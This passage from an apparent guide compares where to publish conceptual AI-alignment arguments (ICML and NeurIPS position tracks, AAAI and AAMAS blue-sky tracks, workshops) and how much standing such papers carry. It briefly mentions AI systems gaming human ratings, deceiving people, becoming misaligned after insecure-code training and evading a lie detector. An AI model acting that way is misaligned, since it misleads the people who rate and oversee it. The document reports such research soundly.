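The conferences try to prevent this. ICML encourages organisers to invite a diverse group of speakers because they are more likely to bring surprising viewpoints, and NeurIPS expects a range of opinions on the workshop's topic. The feedback people get still depends heavily on the atmosphere at the workshop. SafeAI's organisers opened their 2022 meeting by admitting that any of the papers could probably be criticised harshly, and asked people to "temper your criticism with constructive discussions". This request was considerate towards people presenting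 unfinished work, but someone with a conceptual argument needs to hear the harshest objection before a position-track reviewer raises it.

An author can find opponents by submitting to a workshop outside AI safety. People who attend "Can We Trust the Judge?" are likely to build or test automatic graders for language models, and many will have seen a grader reward a bad answer. They could say which of the raters' mistakes a system can exploit in practice, and whether better graders would remove them. If the argument held up, the author would have a much stronger "Alternative Views" section for ICML.

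## What do blue-sky tracks accept?

Blue-sky tracks accept arguments without experiments, as long as the argument opens up research that other people could take on. A paper that warns of a danger from AI therefore does better if it also proposes a problem to work on. AAAI and AAMAS run the two tracks most relevant to alignment. Both also consider who the author is, whereas the criteria for position papers concern only the paper.

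### Prizes for "wacky" ideas

Many blue-sky tracks began with help from the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes ambitious computing research. It wanted open-ended papers, possibly "outrageous" or "wacky" ones, and offered travel awards of $1,000, $750 and $500 for the best three. Its list of sponsored tracks starts in 2010 and includes AAMAS from 2014 and AAAI from 2015, though either conference may have run one earlier without a sponsor.

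The consortium recommended a separate committee of five or six senior researchers, who would all read every submission and then discuss the best ones on a call. It thought spirited discussion worked better for such papers than written comments. This suits conceptual arguments, because a colleague can correct a misreading within minutes. The consortium also let conferences choose the winners on the day, even by audience vote, which gave authors a strong incentive to prepare a good talk but probably favoured good speakers.

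The last AAMAS track on the list is from 2021 and the last AAAI track is from 2022. The Computing Community Consortium still sponsors blue-sky tracks at other conferences, including one on the semantic web and one on multimodal interaction in 2026, according to its *Archive for the 'awards' category*. The latest full calls from AAAI and AAMAS mention neither the consortium nor prizes.

### Who may submit now

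| | AAAI 2026 | AAMAS 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Established researchers, with some exceptions | Anyone, but the chairs check the authors' expertise |
| What authors send | One-page talk outline, CV of up to two pages, paper of two to six pages | Paper of up to four pages, a statement of why it suits the track, a summary of their track record |
| Do reviewers see the authors' names? | Yes | No |
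| Main test | Is the topic promising? | Is the idea visionary, well grounded, rigorous and likely to influence research? |
| Prizes | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Archival? | Yes | Yes |

At AAAI, blue-sky talks are part of the Senior Member Presentation Track, alongside talks that summarise a research area or try to connect two communities. Applicants should be many years past their doctorate, with an international reputation and a substantial record of AI publications. The chairs consider exceptions case by case, and applicants don't need AAAI's official rank of Senior Member. A junior researcher can be a co-author, but the first author has to give the talk.

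AAAI tells reviewers to check the paper's quality and clarity, and the track's chairs make the final decision. It asks presenters of blue-sky talks to convince the audience that their topic is promising and to relate it to existing work as far as possible. The track is continuing, since AAAI (2026) has appointed its chairs for the February 2027 conference in Montréal.

AAMAS has no seniority rule, but it has recently moved closer to one. Its 2026 call, *Blue Sky Ideas*, listed five criteria, all about the paper. For 2027 AAMAS added a sixth, whether the authors have the expertise to "credibly identify, structure, and advocate for this research direction". Only the track chairs see the authors' summary of their record, and AAMAS says the chairs will evaluate it lightly. Even so, the new criterion could count against an independent researcher with a good argument and few publications.

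AAMAS also introduced a two-stage review. Papers are due on November 12, 2026, and reviewers first read them lightly to reject those with no realistic chance. Those rejections go out by November 30. The remaining papers get full reviews, and authors have four days in January to reply and correct any misreading before decisions on January 21.

### A promising problem or a well-argued view

Position-paper reviewers ask whether the author has made a good case for a view, while blue-sky reviewers are more interested in the research that would follow if people took the idea seriously. AAMAS asks its blue-sky reviewers how deeply and widely an idea would affect both the agenda of software-agent researchers and the people the idea is meant to benefit.

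The ratings argument would need a different ending for each track. At ICML, its advice to developers could make a strong position paper even if no researcher changed what they worked on. An AAMAS reviewer would want it to end with an open problem for the field, such as how several agents could check one another's work without learning to approve bad work, though the author wouldn't have to solve it.

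A warning may be eligible even without a programme of research. AAMAS asks authors to explain why their paper presents "a novel vision, open challenge, or paradigm shift", and AAAI includes new problems among the directions it wants. So the author can present the danger itself as an open challenge, if it is specific enough for someone to start work on it. "Prevent AI systems from deceiving people" is too vague. A better challenge would be to find a test on which a system that seeks good ratings would behave differently from an honest one, because researchers could propose such tests and look for ways to defeat them.

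An author can fairly easily turn a worst-case argument into a challenge of this kind by asking for a safety plan that rules out the failure. A reviewer scoring "impact and practicality" may still wonder how likely that failure is. Speculative arguments can work too, since AAMAS rewards "future-thinking", but the author has to say what researchers should do about the forecast.

An argument that people should stop or slow some line of work is much harder to fit into a blue-sky track. A position paper can recommend that, and ICML's own example title begins with "Stop". But AAMAS says it wants blue-sky papers that help its community reach a leading position in AI and computing, and an author who thinks agents are becoming capable too quickly would be arguing against that aim. The track was a little more inviting to such authors in 2019, when AAMAS encouraged papers to reflect on the "potential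 promises and risks" of new methods and applications. The 2026 and 2027 calls still invite debate but no longer mention risks in that passage.

Unlike ICML, AAAI and AAMAS don't require blue-sky papers to include a section on opposing views or take a falsifiable position. However, AAMAS has assessed critical reflection since at least 2019, when it also warned that the track was not for preliminary work. Its emphasis on novelty is a bigger obstacle for alignment authors. A paper arguing that a familiar danger still deserves more attention could pass ICML's main test, but at AAMAS it would also need to raise a new problem.

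### Moral judgement as a research programme

AAAI's 2017 blue-sky track included an alignment-related paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017). AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as which patients receive which donated kidneys. Conitzer and colleagues propose looking for a general way to make moral decisions instead of writing special rules for every case, because AI has made much of its progress through general methods.

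Their first approach uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. In the trust game, one player has $100 and can give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and hands it to a second player, who may return some. If the first player gives up $50, the second receives $150, and if the second returns $75, the first finishes with $125. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who foresaw this would give nothing. In experiments, though, people in both roles usually give some money.

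Conitzer and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to assume the players care about each other's welfare, because what the second player owes depends on what the first has just done. If she has trusted him, keeping everything would be a betrayal. They describe an earlier method that first solves the game for selfish players and then changes the second player's preferences so that he wants her to get back at least what she gave. She can then safely hand over $50, and he can return it and still keep $100.

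The method works only for two players who can both see everything that has happened. Standard game theory also misses some moral distinctions. If a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another, the theory treats the two outcomes as the same, although many people think diverting the train is worse. The paper suggests marking one choice at every decision as the passive one.

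The second route is machine learning. Researchers would describe many dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people to judge them, and train a system to predict the judgements. One objection is that the system could never be more moral than the people who taught it. Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views could cancel out individual mistakes. This works for independent mistakes. If five people each judge correctly 80% of the time, a majority will be right about 94% of the time. But a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most people share, and a system trained on ratings could exploit those mistakes most reliably.

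The paper has no new experiments. It supports its two routes with worked examples, earlier results and an explanation of what each route still lacks, which is what a reader needs to judge whether a research programme is promising. It would be a weak position paper, because it recommends two routes, says there may be others, and doesn't argue hard against anyone.

The paper's own effects are hard to isolate because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was already funding the project. According to the institute's profile of the project, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, the team was pursuing two routes. Conitzer also said that AI wiping out humanity would not be a real threat for a long time, and that his team was working on the hard moral choices people make every day.

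### Aligned systems that fail together

Conitzer's later work is closer to a warning. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), he and Caspar Oesterheld argue that AI systems could cause disasters by interacting with one another, even if each system's aims are almost exactly right. AAAI published the paper in its senior member track, which includes other kinds of talk, but this paper has the form of a blue-sky proposal.

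Suppose two systems provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two choices, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each system wants this too, but it also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9. A system that drops to 6 loses one point of quality but gains two points of bonus, so it scores 10. The other system then has a reason to go lower still, and the only stable outcome is for both to choose 0 and score 2.

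A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the result is the same on a longer scale. If qualities run from 0 to 1,000, the bonus is tiny compared with what the systems have in common, yet a system still benefits from undercutting by one. They add that each system could be perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' interests differ slightly.

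The example is a small worst-case argument. It shows that aligning each system separately is not enough to guarantee a good outcome, but it does not show how often real systems would face such a game. To suggest that the problem matters, the paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index rapidly fell by about 9% and automated traders played a major role. The paper also predicts that such interactions will become more common and have higher stakes.

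Most of the paper goes beyond this warning to set out a research programme on ways AI systems might cooperate when people could not. One way is to let programs read each other's code. The paper uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators score 3 each, two defectors score 1 each, and a lone defector scores 4 while the other player scores 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does.

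Oesterheld had already proposed a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two copies of it play each other, each simulation starts another until one hits the 1% case and cooperates. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects would score 4 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.03, much less than the 3 each player gets when both cooperate.

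But a system that might be inside a simulation has to work out how likely that is, and philosophers disagree about how to do so. The authors' example is a car whose AI wakes up only when the driver gets into serious trouble, and afterwards has no memory of waking. Half of all drivers are good and get into such trouble once, and the other half are bad and do so twice. When the AI wakes up, some philosophers would still put the chance that the driver is good at 1/2. Others would say 1/3, because only one in three awakenings involves a good driver. The answer could affect when the car hands back control.

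As in the 2017 paper, the support comes from worked games and published results. But here Conitzer and Oesterheld defend a clear view against a real objection, that careful alignment of each system would make game theory unnecessary. They end with a call to action, so if ICML's position track had existed then, their paper could plausibly have gone there with an added section on alternative views.

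The Cooperative AI Foundation, which later paid for a prize at an ICML workshop, was one of the paper's two funders. In December 2023, Conitzer (2023) gave a talk about his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know more. The talk and the laboratory share the paper's name, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Work on the agenda evidently continued after the conference, but we can't tell from this how many other researchers took it up.

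### Few papers about catastrophe

Several prize-winning papers at AAAI also dealt with how to make AI behave well. Wright's *Blue Sky Ideas Track Held at AAAI-16* (2016) lists three winners, one of which was about building ethical principles into systems that help groups make decisions. Two years later, Ana Paiva and her co-authors took first place with a paper on agents that encourage people to help one another, as the CRA's *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-18* (2018) reported.

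In 2019 Francesca Rossi and Nicholas Mattei came second with "Building Ethically Bounded AI". They note in their *Great Innovative Idea* summary (Wright, 2019) that a system facing unexpected situations needs some freedom to choose how to reach its goal. Many arguments about catastrophic risk start from this freedom. As their title suggests, Rossi and Mattei treat it as something to limit by design, which gives other researchers work to do.

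None of the nine winning titles from 2016, 2019 and 2022 refers to catastrophic risk. Nine titles are too few to show that the track excludes the subject, and they don't show what else authors submitted.

Alignment still appears in AAAI's senior track. Underline (2026), a site that hosts conference recordings, lists a January 2026 talk by Aarti Singh called "Scaling Up AI Alignment". Singh asks how to align systems with people's expectations when human feedback is limited and hard to collect, which is close to the concern behind the ratings argument. But the talk is an overview of existing efforts, so it may have been a summary talk rather than a blue-sky one.

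A clear blue-sky example from 2025 or 2026 that argues for a catastrophic risk is harder to find. Authors with such an argument may now be sending it to the position tracks at ICML and NeurIPS, which don't require them to be senior or to propose a research programme. AAAI also has a separate technical track for alignment in 2027, which gives authors with results another reason to skip the blue-sky talks.

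## How much status does a paper in these outlets carry?

A position paper at ICML or NeurIPS has the same formal standing as any other paper in the proceedings, and ICML has given position papers more than their proportional share of talks and prizes. It is much harder to tell whether other researchers build on these papers, or whether publishing one helps its author get a job or a grant.

### The same proceedings, with a label

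ICML publishes position papers and main-track papers in the same proceedings, the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). One of its first position papers, *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2024), questions whether a model trained on data scraped from the web really protects privacy. Its citation differs from a main-track paper's only in the word "Position" at the start of the title.

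The 2025 position papers are easier to tell apart from other papers. PMLR's *Volume 267* (2025) orders papers by first author, but the position papers by Alaa, Anthis, Appel and Badawi are missing from their alphabetical places. ICML had promised to include position papers in the proceedings, so the volume probably groups them separately. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists them on a separate page, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), under the heading "Position Paper Track".

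ICML has always required a label at the start of a position paper's title, which was "Position Paper:" in 2024 and is now "Position:". NeurIPS has no such rule, and its example titles carry no label. So the ratings argument would appear on its author's CV as "Position: Developers Should Not Rely on Ratings of Work That Raters Cannot Check" if ICML accepted it, and without the label if NeurIPS did.

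The "Position:" label in a paper's title helps readers avoid mistaking its argument for a finding or expecting experiments. But someone skimming a long CV may see the label and give the paper less credit. Position papers at NeurIPS don't have the label in their titles, so that person would have to open the paper to find out what kind it is.

In 2026, ICML also excused position-paper authors from supplying a reviewer and ranking their own submissions. They could skip the usual impact statement and lay summary too, because ICML expects the paper itself to explain its impact and be accessible to the public. These exemptions don't affect the published paper's standing.

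Most workshop papers lack this standing because they are non-archival. Blue-sky papers have it, but a committee could reasonably treat them as short papers.

### Talks and panels

For 2024, ICML promised position papers and main-track papers the same proportion of talks. It reported 144 orals that year, along with 75 position papers and over 2,600 main-track papers. If the 144 covers both tracks, the same proportion would have meant about four talks for position papers. The figure isn't split by track, so it doesn't show whether ICML kept its promise. In 2025 ICML said only that it would present position papers "as oral talks or posters".

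At ICML 2025, 16% of position papers got a talk, compared with about 3% of main-track papers. dblp lists 12 position papers as orals, 12 as spotlights and 49 as plain posters. ICML's published list of orals mixes the two tracks, and three of its first 16 talks are position papers. The full list has roughly 120 talks, estimated from its length. Subtracting the 12 position papers leaves about 108 talks for 3,260 main-track papers.

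| ICML 2025 | Accepted papers | Orals | Share with an oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-paper track | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Main track | 3,260 | About 108 (estimate) | About 3% |

A position paper was therefore about five times as likely to get a talk as a main-track paper. The main track would have needed about 535 talks to match the position track's share, so only a badly wrong estimate would change this conclusion.

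One likely reason is that ICML wanted sessions devoted to positions. *Oral 1B Positions*, titled "Better Ways to Do Machine Learning", was an hour of four talks. Twelve talks would fill three such sessions, while a proportional share of two or three talks would not have filled one.

A separate session also has a drawback, because it competes with the rest of the programme. Talks ran in four other rooms during that hour. At 10:30, a position paper arguing that mathematically certified defences don't yet make a model secure was presented at the same time as a talk by Betley and colleagues, who reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code had made it misaligned on unrelated tasks. Anyone interested in alignment might have gone to the talk on the experiment. The position paper with the most alarming title that year, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" by Kulveit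 and colleagues, got a plain poster, but so did two-thirds of the papers in the track.

NeurIPS took a different approach in its pilot year. Engelhardt and Rudin had planned to present position papers in talks and poster sessions. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 87 orals for the conference and two separate position-paper panels. A panel suits an argument because other speakers can answer it on the spot. But even with five authors on each panel, the two panels would have represented only a quarter of the 40 accepted papers.

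### Prizes

Position papers were eligible for ICML's general best-paper awards in 2024 and won two of the ten, although they made up only about 3% of accepted papers. ICML chose the ten from 2,610 accepted papers, according to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath and international colleagues win best paper at ICML 2024* (2024). If ICML had chosen the winners at random from the accepted papers, position papers would have had about a 3% chance of winning two or more awards.

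The two winners were the privacy paper by Tramèr and colleagues and *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* by Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024). The second paper examines how the creators of 135 image and text datasets used the word "diversity", and uses methods from the social sciences to recommend how to define and measure it.

ICML has since given position papers an award of their own.

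| Conference | Award | Subjects of the winning position papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Best paper, open to both tracks | Privacy and web data; diversity of datasets |
| ICML 2025 | Outstanding position paper | AI safety and the future of work; peer review |
| ICML 2026 | Outstanding position paper | Alignment methods as tools of censorship |
| ICML 2026 | Honourable mention | Deepfake research and fake intimate images |

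AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) names two winners. Kim, Lee and Lee argued that authors should evaluate their reviewers and that good reviewers should earn formal recognition. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argued that AI safety focuses too much on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks, and neglects AI's effects on people's work. They recommended helping workers through the transition and creating a licensing system to pay people whose data developers use.

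The 2026 winner, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, also criticises the field it addresses. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for stopping a model from producing harmful output would also let a government suppress output it finds inconvenient. They match current alignment techniques to possible and actual cases of misuse. They consider the problem urgent because people are quickly coming to rely on AI for information while politics is becoming more authoritarian.

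The position track's separate award is easier to win than the main track's. In 2025 ICML honoured about 1 in 37 position papers and 1 in 540 main-track papers. The judging was also lighter in 2026, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). For the main track, the programme chairs cut 53 candidates to 22, and a committee of 11 researchers then discussed every one. For the position track, the two track chairs read the area chairs' nominations and chose from them. Their independent rankings were nearly identical, which is reassuring, but the award still depends on two people.

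Position papers could not win a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2025, because the committee chose winners only from the main track and the datasets track (NeurIPS, 2025).

None of the six honoured position papers is mainly about a catastrophe caused by future AI, and the two about safety both criticise the people who work on safety. With so few awards, this could easily be chance. But the 2026 chairs, Agarwal and colleagues, praised clear evidence and practical calls to action, and singled out Ball and Hackemann's "compelling, real-world evidence". An author writing about systems that nobody has built has less such evidence to offer.

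Experimental work on alignment can win recognition in the main track. Taufeeque and colleagues received an honourable mention in 2026 for studying what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal workings. The judges thought describing models in terms of deception and honesty could seem "somewhat anthropomorphic", but they called the problem important, and the paper's experiments and proofs outweighed the concern about vocabulary.

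### Do other researchers use the papers?

Nobody seems to have compared citations to position papers with citations to main-track papers, and it would be early to try. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), which compared conference and workshop papers on language technology, left out recent work so that every paper had at least two and a half years to collect citations. By that standard, even ICML's first position papers, presented in July 2024, will not be ready for comparison until January 2027.

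Citation counts for a few famous position papers are poor evidence of an outlet's status. Most position papers also circulate as preprints, and a well-known author or popular subject attracts citations anywhere. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (Ngo et al.) illustrates this, although it went through ICLR's main track. It circulated for more than a year before ICLR published it, so no one can tell which of its citations are due to ICLR.

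The available citation averages cover whole conferences and don't separate the tracks. Figures in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) work out to about 127 citations per paper for NeurIPS, 56 for AAAI and 230 for ICLR. A few very highly cited papers raise these averages, and the great majority of the papers counted are technical. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether a position paper at NeurIPS would attract more readers than a blue-sky paper at AAAI.

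Talks and prizes are a weak guide as well. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and found that reviewers' quality scores did not predict later citations among the 414 papers presented. This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves little difference to measure. Among the rejected papers that could be traced, those with higher scores received slightly more citations. Many of these rejected papers still did well elsewhere, with 72 appearing at AAAI and 33 at ICML.

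The most direct study of influence and position papers is qualitative. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) reviewed well-known work from 2012 to 2022 that changed what machine learning researchers did. They concluded that such papers usually gave others something new to use or contest, such as a measurement method, a toy system or a set of proposed experiments.

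Yang and colleagues' closest example to a pure position paper is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), which describes five kinds of safety problem in prose and proposes experiments on each. They credit it with structuring much of the later alignment research. Another example is Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson". Both came out years before ICML and NeurIPS had position tracks, so an argument could evidently become influential without one.

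Yang and colleagues chose these examples because they had succeeded, and they say the list is not a representative sample. Many forgotten papers may also have offered experiments or measurements, in which case offering them would not explain the success. The advice is still sensible for the ratings argument, because publishing a set of tasks with hidden answer keys gives readers something to do with the argument, even if they disagree with it.

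The same study offers some evidence on whether reviewers mark down papers that rely on argument alone. Yang and colleagues used a language model to classify 191 position papers from 2025, both accepted and rejected, by the kind of evidence or tool each one centred on. The 24 papers that centred on no evidence or tool had an average rating of 6.5 out of 10, and the 88 built around measurements averaged 6.4. The study found no reliable link between a paper's rating and how closely it tied its argument to evidence or tools.

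This suggests that reviewers on these tracks did not mark papers down for relying on argument alone. However, a second language model gave the same score for closeness only half the time, and many rejected papers were missing because their authors had withdrawn them. The result also may not apply to hiring committees, which have not agreed to judge position papers as these reviewers had.

### Hiring and promotion

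*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML "a valuable commodity used to evaluate researchers", but it describes the years before those conferences had position tracks. No known hiring or promotion rule specifies how to count a position paper.

Some evaluators use published conference rankings. Two of the best known are CORE and the China Computer Federation's recommended list. These rankings grade conferences as a whole, so an evaluator who applied one mechanically would give an ICML position paper ICML's full grade and an AAAI blue-sky paper AAAI's. A workshop paper would probably get no grade.

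Employers have celebrated prize-winning position papers as they would any other prize-winning paper, though the evidence is anecdotal. The University of Waterloo announced that Kamath had won "best paper" at ICML. Smith's biography of him on AIhub, a news site about AI research, lists the award without mentioning the position track. Sony AI's *Ushering in Needed Change in the Pursuit of More Diverse Datasets* (2024) omits "Position" from the title of the winning paper. These descriptions are fair because position papers won the general award in 2024.

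The distinction can blur even where the award is separate. One winner of the 2026 position award wrote, in a German post that AIhub (2026) collected, that it honoured their paper as the conference's best contribution, although ICML had also given two outstanding paper awards in the main track. All these cases involve prizewinners and people with a reason to promote them, so they are weak evidence of the status of an ordinary position paper.

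One employer does list position papers separately. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) reported that its researchers were presenting "over 130 accepted papers" and, separately, six position papers. But it also listed four journal papers separately, and journal papers don't have lower status. Google may have just followed the structure of the programme.

The claim that committees discount these papers also lacks data. Yang and colleagues argue that a paper proposing a new direction may look like speculation to people deciding on jobs, grants and tenure, and that junior researchers take the greatest risk. They think a paper criticising an existing benchmark is safer because it makes a definite contribution that others can cite. They suggest this may be one reason three-quarters of the papers they studied proposed changes to existing practice, but they did not survey any committees.

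Researchers could test this by sending members of hiring committees the same CV in two versions, one with "Position:" in the paper titles and one without, and comparing the ratings. A third version could replace the position papers with experimental ones, to show whether committees care about the label or the kind of work.

Workshop papers seem to carry status mainly when they win awards. The University of Stuttgart publicised a best-paper award and a runner-up award in *Two Award-Winning Papers at ICML 2026 Workshops* (2026), and Oxford publicised a workshop winner in 2022. Both Stuttgart papers introduced benchmarks. A conceptual workshop paper probably helps its author's career mainly indirectly, through the people the author meets and the fuller paper that may follow.

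Acceptance to a blue-sky track depends partly on the status authors already have, since AAAI and AAMAS both consider their record. A talk there may confirm a senior researcher's standing, but someone who needs a first publication to get hired will struggle to place one in AAAI's track.

### Grants

Funders' rules on these outlets are just as hard to find. One position paper, *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), which proposes rewarding reviewers with credits, states that it is not technical work and that no organisation or grant paid for it. Funders may avoid such work, or the author may never have asked for funding, since an argument costs little to write.

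The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded the research for Conitzer's AAAI papers before the papers came out. This shows that some funders value conceptual work on AI, but not that publishing it in a blue-sky track helps to win the next grant.

The risk of relying on these outlets depends on the rest of an author's CV. Someone with several experimental papers loses little if a committee ignores a position paper, and gains a full ICML publication if the committee counts it. An independent researcher whose papers are all conceptual arguments has no other work for a committee to count, and may do better with funders and employers who already care about alignment and will read the papers themselves.
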